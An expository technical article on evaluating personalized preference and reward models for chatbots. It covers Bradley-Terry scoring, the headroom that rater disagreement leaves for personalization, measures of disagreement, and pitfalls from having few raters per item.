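# Evaluating personalization separately on contested and consensus items

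## What a personalized preference model predicts and how it is scored

A personalized preference model is a computer program that predicts which of two responses a particular person will prefer. Chatbot developers use preference models to choose among candidate answers and to train chatbots to give answers people like. Most preference models make the same prediction for everyone. A personalized model also uses information about the user or their past choices, so it can correctly predict the choices of two people who disagree. How much this helps depends on how often people disagree, which varies a great deal from one comparison to the next.

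*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives two answers to a question from a collection of chatbot requests, which asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal taste. The people who compared the two disagreed about which was better, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to length. In a hypothetical second pair, both answers to the same question are 53 words long and differ in one sentence. One correctly states that gold costs more than silver by weight, and the other states the reverse. Nearly everyone who notices the error will reject the second answer, including the people who disagreed about the first pair.

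Disagreement is a property of an item, meaning one prompt together with the two specific responses being compared. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce two items from a dataset of summaries, each with 22 votes. The votes split 11 to 11 between two summaries of a post about a road trip across the US, and 22 to 0 between two summaries of a post about dating a married man. Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends heavily on the gap in quality between the two texts, which is a property of the pair.

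The prompt still affects how much raters disagree. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) places prompts on a spectrum from objective to subjective, with the capital of France near one end and the morality of abortion near the other. But raters can split even on a question about the capital of France, if both answers say Paris and one adds three paragraphs of history.

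### From choices to scores

A rater is a person who records a choice between responses. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, without having to grade either. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues prefer this format in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) because a consistent grading scale is hard to set across many different people.

A reward model turns such choices into scores. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction: engineers take a trained language model, remove its final output layer, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

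P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point gap gives 73%, and a three-point gap gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 101 and 100 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

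A shared model leaves the user out of this formula. Its score is r(x, y), for prompt x and response y, so its prediction is the same for everyone. On the road-trip item, the score gap that best fits the 11 to 11 vote is zero, which gives each of the 22 raters a 50% chance of preferring either response. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the same problem for a user who likes formal answers and another who likes casual ones, where the shared score averages the two preferences and satisfies neither user. Trained models often fail to reach even this compromise. Zhang and colleagues found that shared models score one response above the other about as strongly on pairs where raters disagree as on pairs where they agree. In one of their models, which scored responses on a five-point scale, the gap was 1.57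 points where raters agreed and 1.22 points where they disagreed.

A personalized model adds the user, u, to the score:

P(a preferred to b | x, u) = σ(r(x, a, u) − r(x, b, u))

For the necklace question, the long answer might score 1.5 points above the short one for a reader who likes detail and 1.5 points below it for a reader in a hurry. The model then predicts an 82% chance that the first reader prefers the long answer and an 18% chance that the second does. On the pair with the wrong price, the score gap might be three points in the same direction for both readers, so knowing u doesn't change the prediction.

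Researchers have put u into the model in several ways. The simplest is to train a separate reward model for each person, which *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses as a baseline. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a few scoring directions that all users share and gives each user a set of weights over them, so a new user needs only new weights. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a description of the user from past choices, then adds it to the prompt of the model that predicts the next choice.

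### Contested, consensus and shared-answer items

A contested item is one on which raters differ in a stable way. If the same people judged the necklace answers again next week, roughly the same ones should pick the long answer. A split caused by careless clicking does not count, since no model of a person can predict a careless click. Few datasets include repeat judgments from the same person, so the evidence for stability is mostly indirect. Zhang and colleagues read samples of disputed pairs and attributed over 75% of the disagreements to factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, though the raters might have given different reasons. Kirk and colleagues found that preferences differed even among participants who had typed nearly the same prompt, including seven religious and seven irreligious people who asked whether God exists.

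On a consensus item, nearly all raters choose the same response. Their reasons for agreeing determine how a personalized model should treat someone who disagrees.

Sometimes raters' agreement is only a matter of taste. In the 22 to 0 vote, the losing summary contains a garbled sentence about what friends see, and the winner explains the situation clearly. No fact determines which is better, so a 23rd rater who preferred the loser would just have unusual taste, and a personalized model should predict that preference.

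A user who prefers a response that gets a verifiable fact wrong is mistaken. Liu and colleagues reproduce a case in which a participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and the participant preferred the second answer, which was correct. A safety rule excludes a response regardless of what the user would like. For example, if one response declines to help poison a neighbor and the other supplies a method, the rule excludes the second. A shared-answer item is a consensus item on which such a fact or rule supports the agreement.

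The votes do not always match the standard, though. One disputed pair that Zhang and colleagues collected responds to a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects the idea and the other offers methods. Many people would say that a rule applies there, but the raters split, so the item fails the test for consensus. Raters also split over pairs with factual errors, because they overlook mistakes or disagree about how much they matter. Zhang and colleagues drew their pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two collections of chatbot comparisons with several raters per pair, and errors contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Sorting items by votes alone will therefore misclassify some factual questions as contested.

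### The datasets

Sorting items into contested and consensus is easier when many people have judged each one. The simplest measure of disagreement is the minority share, the fraction of an item's raters who did not choose the majority response. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few datasets have several raters per item and also keep each rater's own label. Work on personalized models relies on five datasets, most of which have either one human rater per item or none.

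The Reddit TL;DR dataset comes from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). Paid raters compared pairs of short summaries of Reddit posts, and the public release contains 64,832 comparisons. Most comparisons have only one rater's vote, but 10 to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so some have many. Raters agreed with one another 72% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

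PRISM has 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries. They wrote their own prompts, so an item normally has one rater. They rated up to four responses on a slider that the software recorded as 1 to 100. Ryan and colleagues turn these ratings into comparisons by pairing all the responses within a turn and dropping pairs with nearly equal ratings.

On Chatbot Arena, a free public website, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Here too each item has one rater, and most raters cast few votes. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Xu and colleagues found only 38 users in the public data with at least 25 comparisons to train on.

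*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated users. It collects 10,402 prompts with eight good responses each and scores every response with ten existing reward models. Each user is a set of weights over the ten models, and the user's score for a response is the weighted sum of the models' scores. Any number of such users can rate any item, and each always gives the same response the same score, which makes them more consistent than people.

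In P-SOUPS, from *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 plays the rater under one of six instructions. The instructions form three opposed pairs: answers for a schoolchild or a PhD student, concise or exhaustive answers, and friendly or unfriendly answers. Several simulated raters judge each item, and nearly every item is contested by design.

### Pairwise accuracy

The standard metric for all of these models is pairwise accuracy, which *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) defines as the proportion of test examples in which the chosen response gets a higher score than the rejected one. The model must not have trained on the test comparisons. Only the order of the two scores matters, so giving the chosen response a 51% probability counts as much as giving it 99%. Accuracy is measured against the user's choice, so if a user picked an answer with a factual error, the model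 gets credit for predicting that.

For a personalized model, researchers compute accuracy for each user and then average over users. Pooling all comparisons instead can give a considerably different result. Suppose one user has 900 test comparisons and the model gets 80% of them right, while another has 100 and the model gets 50%. Pooled accuracy is 77%, but the average over the two users is 65%. Papers sometimes mix the two methods. On Chatbot Arena, Xu and colleagues report pooled figures for two of the older systems and per-user averages for the rest.

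Per-user figures are useful in their own right. Dong and colleagues found that one of eight simulated users from PersonalLLM agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time. A shared model that follows the majority will mispredict most of that user's choices, and an average over all eight users will barely show it.

The gain from personalization is the personalized model's accuracy minus the shared model's accuracy on the same items. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) computes this difference for each user. A difference of zero means that the user-specific part of the model has learned nothing that carries over to new choices. The paper also compares each user's own scoring direction with one fitted to another user chosen at random. This test is easier to pass than the comparison with the shared model, because another user's scoring direction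 can predict a user's choices less accurately than the shared model does.

Recent average accuracies from Xu and colleagues, for users whose choices were part of the training data, look like this:

| Dataset | Users | Shared Bradley-Terry model | LoRe (personalized) | PerSPL (personalized) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | simulated | 88.8% | 94.6% | 95.7% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 100 labels per user | real | 63.2% | 65.3% | 70.7% |
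| Chatbot Arena | real | 80.3% | 81.3% | 83.0% |

LoRe and PerSPL score responses the same way, but PerSPL also learns from a large pool of unlabeled responses, so not all of its lead over the shared model comes from personalization. The figures are also noisy. The shared model's accuracy on Reddit TL;DR had a standard deviation of 4.8 points over five runs.

Even a precise average can hide disagreements on individual items. *Whose Gold?* shows this in a related problem, ranking chatbots. It compared crowdworkers with screened experts on 2,885 MultiPref items where each group was unanimous. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the items, but these reversals canceled out, so both groups ranked the six chatbots identically.

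The same thing can happen with accuracy. PerSPL's 2.7-point lead on Chatbot Arena amounts to about 15 more correct predictions over the 571 test comparisons. A model could gain that lead by getting 15 more contested items right and changing nothing else. It could also get 40 more contested items right but 25 more wrong among those on which everyone agrees, including some where the response it now favors contains a factual error. Average accuracy would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which items the model improved on.

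## Why only disagreement leaves room for personalization

The more an item's raters disagree, the more a personalized model could improve on a shared one. If they all agree, the personalized model could gain nothing, however much it knows about the user.

### The ceiling on a shared model

Suppose ten people judge the same item, and seven prefer response A while three prefer response B. A shared model has to make one prediction for all ten, and its best choice is A, which is right for seven of them. More training data can't raise its accuracy on this item above 70%.

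In general, if a fraction p of raters prefers A, a shared model's accuracy on the item is either p or 1 − p, so the most it can reach is:

shared ceiling on one item = max(p, 1 − p)

A shared model gives every rater the same answer, so on each item it can at best match the most common rating and get the rest wrong. Its maximum accuracy on a test set is the average of these limits across items. For example, suppose ten raters label each of 100 items, and they agree unanimously on 60, split 7 to 3 on 30, and split 5 to 5 on 10. The best possible shared model scores 100%, 70% and 50% on these groups, for an overall accuracy of 86%.

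Suppose seven of ten people choose A on an item and three choose B. A shared model makes the same prediction for everyone, so its accuracy can't exceed 70%. A personalized model can predict A for the seven and B for the three, and a perfect one would reach 100% if each person always made the same choice. The item therefore has at most 30 points of headroom, which is the gap between the best possible personalized accuracy and the best possible shared accuracy. A unanimous item has no headroom, because a shared model can already be right about everyone.

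The test set in the example has 14 points of headroom. The 7 to 3 items contribute nine of them and the evenly split items contribute five. If a personalized model beats the best shared model by three points, it has captured about a fifth of that headroom. Its gain is 7.5 points on the 40 items with any disagreement, but averaging in the 60 unanimous items reduces it to three.

These are maximum figures, because people sometimes contradict themselves. Dong and colleagues suggest people's consistency with their own earlier choices probably doesn't exceed 90%, a figure they borrow from reliability standards for surveys.

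Dong and colleagues also define a "room for personalization" as the gap between the accuracy of a non-personalized reward model and users' own consistency. If the reward model is an actual trained model, this gap is a looser quantity than headroom because it includes errors that a better shared model would fix. The same caution applies to *Personalized RewardBench*, where the best frontier model stays below 76% in every domain while an oracle is nearly perfect. Some of that gap of more than 20 points may not come from differences between users.

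### Why 50% is usually the wrong baseline

A shared model has no information about the user, but it can still score above the 50% expected from a coin flip on pairwise comparisons because it can use information about the responses. It scores exactly 50% on an item only when the tested choices on that item split evenly. On a 7 to 3 item, it scores 70% if it predicts the majority's choice and 30% if it doesn't. A personalized model that gets 65% on a set of 7 to 3 items is therefore 15 percentage points above the coin flip and five points below a shared model that always predicts the majority's choice.

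How far off the 50% baseline is depends on the dataset. Dong and colleagues computed how often each user's choices match the majority vote, which approximates what the best shared model would score for that user:

| Dataset | Users | Match with majority vote, lowest to highest user |
|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 51% to 59% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 real | 81% to 87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 33% to 93% |

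In P-SOUPS, where the simulated raters follow opposed instructions, 50% is roughly the right baseline. On Reddit TL;DR, 50% is more than 30 points too low, though the majority vote is a rough estimate because there are only five raters. If those raters are 90% consistent, only three to nine points of room for improvement remain. Dong and colleagues also conclude that the dataset has limited potential for personalization.

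PersonalLLM needs a different baseline for each user. Its simulated users never contradict themselves, so personalization could add up to 7 points for the user who agrees with the majority most often and up to 67 for the user who agrees with it least often.

### Stable differences and noise

The same 7 to 3 vote can arise in several ways, some of which leave no room for personalization. Let z be the probability that a particular user picks response A when asked. A user with z = 1 always picks A, and a user with z = 0.5 is equally likely to pick either response.

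Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, use this quantity to work out what personalization can add. Their setting is AI agents that plan and carry out tasks, where one user might want a day in Tokyo built around museums and another might want one built around anime. The mathematics is the same for any choice between two responses. A shared model does best by predicting the response that users pick more often on average, and a personalized model does best by predicting each user's own likelier choice. Writing E for the average over users:

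shared ceiling = max(E[z], 1 − E[z])

personalized ceiling = E[max(z, 1 − z)]

headroom = E|z − ½| − |E[z] − ½|

E[z] is the fraction p from before, since it is the share of votes that A should get. The last line follows from the other two because max(z, 1 − z) equals ½ + |z − ½|. It compares the average distance of users' z values from ½ with the distance of the average z from ½. When some users lean toward A and others toward B, their leanings offset each other in the average z, but their distances don't. Headroom is therefore never negative, and it is zero when no two users lean in opposite directions.

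Here are four groups of users who would all produce a vote of about 70% for A:

| Users | Shared ceiling | Personalized ceiling | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 70% | 100% | 30 points |
| 75% pick A nine times in ten, 25% pick B nine times in ten | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| Half pick A nine times in ten, half choose at random | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Everyone picks A seven times in ten | 70% | 70% | 0 |

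If each user picks A 70% of the time, the item looks contested because about three in ten users pick B, but which users pick B varies by chance each time the question is asked. Nothing about a user helps predict whether they will pick B, so a personalized model can do no better than predicting A for everyone.

In the group where half choose at random, some users care about the choice and others don't. But no user leans toward B, so the best prediction is still A for everyone. Zhang, Li and colleagues write that headroom is typically positive when preferences are heterogeneous and that it grows with disagreement. This group is an exception, because headroom requires some users to choose A with probability above ½ and others with probability below ½. Differences in how strongly people prefer the same response don't create headroom.

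Votes alone can't distinguish these groups when each person votes once. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) models a rater's stable set of responses separately from rating error and the effect of having to choose a single option. Forced choice matters in pairwise comparisons because a rater who finds both responses equally good still has to pick one.

The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on pooled preferences can't distinguish unanimous cases from evenly split ones. This seems too strong as a claim about what is possible, since a well-fitted Bradley-Terry model gives the two cases very different score gaps. But we can't tell from pooled votes whether an even split comes from two firm camps or from people who don't care. The score gap is zero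 either way, though personalization could gain up to 50 points with the two camps and nothing with the indifferent people.

### Shared and private taste

Psychologists who study beauty have a similar problem. They want to know how much of a person's rating of a face or a painting reflects a standard that everyone shares, and how much is that person's own taste. The usual approach treats a rating as a sum:

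rating = item effect + user effect + user-by-item effect + noise

In these studies, an "item" is a single face, picture or response to a prompt that a person rates. The item effect is how much people like the item on average. The user effect is how high a person's ratings are in general. The user-by-item effect is how much more or less that person likes the item than the item and user effects predict. Noise is the part of a rating that changes from one occasion to the next.

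To see which of these can change a user's ordering, subtract the rating of response b from the rating of response a:

difference = (item effect of a − item effect of b) + (user-by-item effect of a − user-by-item effect of b) + noise

The user effect drops out of a pairwise comparison because it raises or lowers both ratings equally. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* gives the example of two people who rate the same three images 1, 2, 3 and 5, 6, 7. The second person rates every image four points higher, but both put the images in the same order. Learning only how generous each user is would therefore make a model much better at predicting their ratings but no better at predicting their pairwise choices.

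Item effects are the same for everyone, so a shared model can learn them, and noise is unpredictable. Only the user-by-item effect can consistently put a above b for one person and below it for another, and only if it is large enough to outweigh the average gap between them. If people on average rate a two points above b, a user whose own taste moves the gap one point toward b will still prefer a.

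In 2006 the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp proposed a "beholder index" to measure the balance between private and shared taste. One version divides the variance of the user-by-item effect by the combined variance of the user-by-item and item effects, so a value above one half means private taste contributes more than shared taste. Another version also counts the user effect as private taste. *Warm, lively, rough?*, a study of how people respond to artworks, describes both versions without strongly favoring either. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* counts only the user-by-item effect, since a person's high ratings may just reflect how they use the scale. This version is the relevant one for pairwise choices, where the user effect cancels. Both versions require each participant to rate everything twice, because a single unusual rating could reflect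 either taste or a slip.

Studies of this kind have found a lot of private taste in some judgments and little in others. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports that Hönekopp found only about half of the stable variance in ratings of facial attractiveness was shared. The paper itself found that tastes in voices were also highly individual.

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* compared people's agreement with one another to their agreement with themselves. When participants rated the gender of unfamiliar faces twice, their two sets of ratings correlated at 0.87. Ratings from different participants correlated at 0.79, so nearly everything stable in these ratings was shared. For ratings of how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.62 within participants and 0.37 between them. A personalized model would add little on gender and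 considerably more on dominance, even though the dominance ratings are noisier.

Average ratings can be precise even when individuals disagree. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, participants rated the beauty of a set of images. When the researchers repeatedly split the participants into random halves, the average ratings from the two halves had a mean correlation of 0.976. Pairs of individual participants, however, had a mean correlation of only about 0.40. A shared model could learn the average ratings almost perfectly and still predict many individuals' ratings poorly, although some of the difference between individuals will be noise.

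The balance between shared and private taste also depends on what people rate and how they rate it. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* found that shared taste was the larger part of judgments of masculinity but the smaller part of judgments of trustworthiness. Forcing people to answer yes or no increased the shared part. Chatbot comparisons are also forced choices, so an estimate of private taste from a rating scale may not apply to them. Hönekopp's results also depended considerably on how varied the faces were. Headroom likewise depends on the test set as much as on the raters. With the same raters, there will be more headroom on pairs of equally good responses than on pairs where one response is garbled.

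### Gains and losses that headroom doesn't explain

Personalization raises the highest achievable accuracy only on contested items. A personalized model can still score higher than a shared one on consensus items, because trained shared models fall short of the accuracy they could reach. Suppose a shared model gets 85% on a set of unanimous items and a personalized model gets 90%. The personalized model gains five points, even though a shared model could in principle get every item right.

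When users disagree, a shared model gets contradictory labels, which Dong and colleagues say makes preferences hard to learn. A model that knows who gave each label can attribute the contradictions to differences between users, and may therefore estimate what everyone likes better than a shared model does.

Even so, a shared model could make the same gain, because the right prediction on a unanimous item doesn't depend on the user. The personalized model becomes a shared model if it is given the same user's profile no matter who is asking. If every user faces the same unanimous items, the accuracies from the different profiles average to the personalized model's 90%, so at least one profile must do that well. The five points come from predicting the shared answer better, which doesn't require knowing the individual user.

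On Reddit TL;DR, both the shared model and PerSPL in tests by Xu and colleagues scored well below the 81% to 87% that Dong and colleagues found for the majority vote. The results are only roughly comparable because the two papers used different raters, but the gap means that much of PerSPL's 7.5-point gain could have nothing to do with individual taste.

Personalization can also reduce accuracy on contested items. The result from Zhang, Li and colleagues, that personalization is never worse, compares the best possible models of each kind, but a real model may misjudge its users. Suppose it identifies each user's preferred response with probability q, whether that user is in the majority or the minority, so that its accuracy on the item is q. To beat the best shared model, q must be above 50% on a 5 to 5 item, 70% on a 7 to 3 item and 90% on a 9 to 1 item. On a unanimous item, the personalized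 model can at best match the shared model, and every wrong guess about a user lowers its accuracy. A well-calibrated model avoids these losses by predicting the majority's choice unless it has strong evidence that a user differs.

### The theory of user diversity

Headroom is a limit on what a model could achieve with perfect knowledge of its users. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) mathematically studies the separate problem of how quickly a model can acquire that knowledge. Kang was motivated by conflicting experiments, some of which find that personalized methods perform better, while others find that non-personalized baselines often match or beat them.

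In Kang's model, every response has a list of features, such as how detailed or formal it is. The features are the same for all users, but each user has their own weights, and a user's reward from a response is the weighted sum of its features. In each round, a random user sends a prompt, sees some responses and picks one, following the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to more than two options. The system then refits its estimates of the features and weights to all the choices so far. Its regret in a round is the expected reward that users lose if they get the response it ranks first instead of their true favorite.

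Kang proves that if the users are diverse enough, total regret stays below a fixed limit however many rounds follow. If they aren't, total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, for every learning method in a broad class. "Diverse enough" means that the users' weights together cover every direction in feature space that could change which response is best. For example, if no user cares about humor, a learner can't tell from their choices which responses are funny. For learning from a fixed collection of past choices, Kang proves that the number of choices needed to reduce expected regret to ε grows only as log(1/ε), so each tenfold reduction in regret requires about the same number of additional choices.

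The proofs assume a fixed, finite set of users whose rewards are weighted sums of shared features. They also assume that the candidate models form a closed and bounded set, and that for almost every prompt, each user prefers one response to all others by at least a fixed margin. That last assumption excludes the indifferent users who produce some of the noisiest votes.

Kang describes diversity as both necessary and sufficient for fast learning, but the claim that it is necessary has a problem. In the part on past choices, Kang shows that the bounded set and the fixed margin guarantee that any model with substantial regret also predicts users' choices measurably worse than the true model does. In the part on learning round by round, Kang shows that this guarantee is equivalent to the diversity condition. Together, these results imply that the condition holds whenever the other assumptions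 do, so the case of slow learning never arises. This makes sense because a feature that no current user cares about can't affect any current user's favorite response, so failing to learn it causes no regret until a new user arrives who does care.

The theory also doesn't prove that a personalized model beats a shared one, because regret measures the distance from each user's favorite response, not from a shared model's response. If every user had identical weights, a personalized model could still learn quickly under Kang's assumptions, but a shared model would serve those users just as well. Kang's simulations don't make the comparison either, because they ran only the personalized learner. With ten users and 400,000 rounds, its total regret had almost stopped growing by the halfway point.

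Users with diverse weights can still agree on every pair in a test set. Suppose two users both give accuracy a weight of 1, but one gives brevity a weight of 0.1 and the other −0.1. Their weights cover both features, which satisfies a simple test for diversity from Kang. But if one response is a point more accurate and a point briefer than another, it scores 1.1 points higher for the first user and 0.9 points higher for the second, so both prefer it. They disagree only when the difference in brevity is more than ten times the difference in accuracy. A test set without such pairs would leave no room for personalization between these two users.

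## Measuring disagreement when several people rate the same item

When several people have rated the same item, their votes give a direct estimate of how much users disagree about it. There are several ways to turn the votes into a number.

### Five measures on one example

Suppose ten raters compare two responses, and seven choose A while three choose B. The simplest measure is whether anyone disagreed. Another measure is the minority share, which is 30% here. A cut-off turns this share into a yes-or-no label. Dong and colleagues call an item highly controversial if at least 30% of users differ from the majority, so this item just qualifies.

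The other three measures use the full distribution of labels. If p_k is the fraction of raters who gave label k:

entropy = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Gini impurity = 1 − Σ p_k²

pairwise disagreement = pairs of raters who gave different labels ÷ all pairs of raters

Entropy measures how unpredictable a randomly drawn label is. Search researchers compute it over the pages people click. For the 7 to 3 vote it is 0.88 bits, and an even split gives 1 bit. Gini impurity is the chance that two labels drawn at random with replacement differ, which here is 0.42. Pairwise disagreement is the share of rater pairs that disagree. Ten raters form 45 pairs, and 7 × 3 = 21 of them disagree, which gives 0.47.

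| Vote | Any disagreement | Minority share | At least 30% dissent | Entropy | Gini impurity | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | no | 0% | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 to 1 | yes | 10% | no | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 7 to 3 | yes | 30% | yes | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 5 to 5 | yes | 50% | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

When there are two labels and every item has the same number of raters, the last three measures rank items in the same order as the minority share does. The minority share is the easiest to interpret, because it equals the item's headroom if every rater is consistent.

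Graded labels can change how items rank by entropy. Suppose raters have five options, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. If five of ten raters say that A is much better and five say that A is slightly better, the entropy is 1 bit, although everyone prefers A. If seven say that A is much better and three say that B is much better, the entropy is lower, at 0.88 bits, although this is the item with headroom for personalization. Evaluators can avoid this by merging the grades into "prefers A", "tie" and "prefers B" before measuring disagreement.

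Ties cause a different problem. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measure disagreement about a pair of responses with this formula:

1 − (votes for the more popular response + half of the ties) ÷ all votes

If 25 raters all call the responses equally good, the result is 0.5. The result is also 0.5 when half the raters firmly prefer one response and half firmly prefer the other, but only this split leaves room for personalization to help.

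### Whether the choice of measure matters

Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, for each of 750 chatbot responses, and 25 comparisons for each of 500 pairs. The prompts were open-ended, such as a request for a metaphor about time. The researchers compared people's average judgments with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four language models prompted to act as judges. None of these models had information about the rater, so they are all shared models.

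The scorers agreed less with people on disputed pairs. Over all 500 pairs, the best reward model had a correlation of 0.40 with the human judgments, and the language model GPT-4o, judging overall quality, had a correlation of 0.24. On the 325 most disputed pairs, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.03.

Jiang and colleagues also tried six ways of selecting the most disputed items, apparently using the ratings of single responses. They describe the findings as consistent across these methods. That is true for the language models, which scored each response by how probable they found its text. Their correlation with people was lower on the 30 most disputed responses than on the full set under all six measures. For the reward models, the result depends on the measure:

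| Responses included | Reward models, disputed by entropy | Reward models, disputed by minority share |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 120 most disputed | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 60 most disputed | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 30 most disputed | −0.07 | 0.38 |

Some of this difference is probably chance, since a correlation computed from 30 responses has a standard error of about 0.2. But the two measures also select different kinds of response. Entropy is highest when ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, which forces the average to be close to 3. If the averages barely differ from one response to the next, even a good scorer will correlate poorly with them. A response can have a high minority share and an average further from 3. For example, if a third of raters give it a 3, a third a 4 and a third a 5, its minority share is 67% and its average is 4.

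The falling correlations on disputed pairs have a similar weakness, because removing the pairs with clear winners also removes the largest differences in human judgment. The drop is therefore weak evidence that shared models do worse than they could on disputed items. Correlation with an average also measures how well a scorer predicts shared taste, whereas a personalized model is supposed to predict departures from it. For pairwise choices, a better method is to group items by minority share and compute each model's accuracy on individual votes within each group.

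### What the figures imply for three datasets

Dong and colleagues report both any disagreement and at least 30% dissent for the three datasets on which they tested personalized models:

| Dataset | Users | Any disagreement | At least 30% dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 real | 49% | 27% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% |

The 30% cut-off corresponds to a different vote in each dataset. With five raters, only a 3 to 2 vote reaches it. With six, a 4 to 2 vote is enough, and with eight, it takes a 5 to 3 vote.

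P-SOUPS has no unanimous items, so it can test whether a method can learn opposed tastes but not whether the method loses accuracy where people agree. Dong and colleagues warn that results on such a deliberately divided dataset may not generalize.

If all five raters judged every TL;DR item, 51% of items are unanimous, 22% split 4 to 1 and 27% split 3 to 2. Two randomly chosen raters would then agree 75% of the time, which is close to the 72% reported for the full dataset. TL;DR is the only one of the three datasets with large groups of both unanimous and closely divided items, so it is the best suited to comparing results on consensus and contested items.

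PersonalLLM looks much more contested than TL;DR by the first measure and less contested by the second. On 71% of its items, one or two of the eight users disagree with the majority. Some users do so far more often than others, so a test on PersonalLLM should include results by user as well as by item.

The gains Dong and colleagues measured fit these figures. Personalization helped most on P-SOUPS, while on TL;DR all but one method performed about equally well. But three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, especially since two of them use simulated users.

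Even within a single dataset, the share of disputed pairs depends on how disagreement is defined. Zhang and colleagues count 39% of MultiPref pairs as disputed, meaning that raters disagree about which response is better and did not all choose a tie or a slight preference. The share falls to 11% if raters on both sides must strongly prefer their choice. For HelpSteer2 the figures are 24% and 15%. Zhang and colleagues restored HelpSteer2 items with high disagreement, which the standard release omits, so personalization would have less to gain in a test on the standard release.

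### Errors from having few raters

A few votes are a poor guide to how a larger population would split. If 90% of people would choose A, three randomly chosen raters all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73%, so 27% of such items look disputed. If only 70% would choose A, all three agree with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 37%, so many of these contested items look unanimous.

| Raters per item | 90/10 item shows some disagreement | 90/10 item reaches 30% dissent | 70/30 item looks unanimous |
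|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 27% | 37% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| 10 | 65% | 7% | 3% |
| 25 | 93% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

Having more raters makes it less likely that a 70/30 item will look unanimous, but more likely that at least one person will dissent on a 90/10 item. Rates of "any disagreement" therefore aren't comparable between datasets with different numbers of raters. The problem can also arise within a dataset, such as HelpSteer2, which has three to five raters per item. Pairwise disagreement doesn't have this bias. Two raters differ on a 90/10 item 18% of the time, so the measure averages 0.18 with either three raters or 25, although the estimate for any single item is much noisier with three.

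Misclassified items also make the groups more alike. Suppose half of a test set consists of 90/10 items and half of 70/30 items, with three raters each. About a third of the items that look unanimous are really 70/30 items. The true minority share averages 17% among the items that look unanimous and 24% among those that look disputed. The 20-point difference between the two kinds of item shrinks to seven points between the groups, and any difference in the gain from personalization will shrink as well.

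The number of raters needed also depends on the purpose. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) studies how many are needed to compare two models reliably. On DICES, a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, the best number of raters per item for one metric rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis accounted for each rater's behavior across items. Both numbers are for detecting a difference over a whole test set, and both are far above the four raters per item in MultiPref or the three to five in HelpSteer2.

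### Leaving out the tested rater's label

An evaluator can also create a false difference between contested and consensus items by using the same vote both to sort an item and to test the model.

Suppose three people rate every item, and each vote has an independent 70% chance of being for A. A shared model that always predicts A is right 70% of the time. The evaluator then separates the items on which all three raters agreed from the rest and tests the model on one of the three votes. The model scores 93% on the unanimous items and 57% on the others, a gap of 36 points, even though all the items are alike. A predictor that follows the majority of the three votes scores 100% on the unanimous items, because the vote it has to predict always belongs to the majority.

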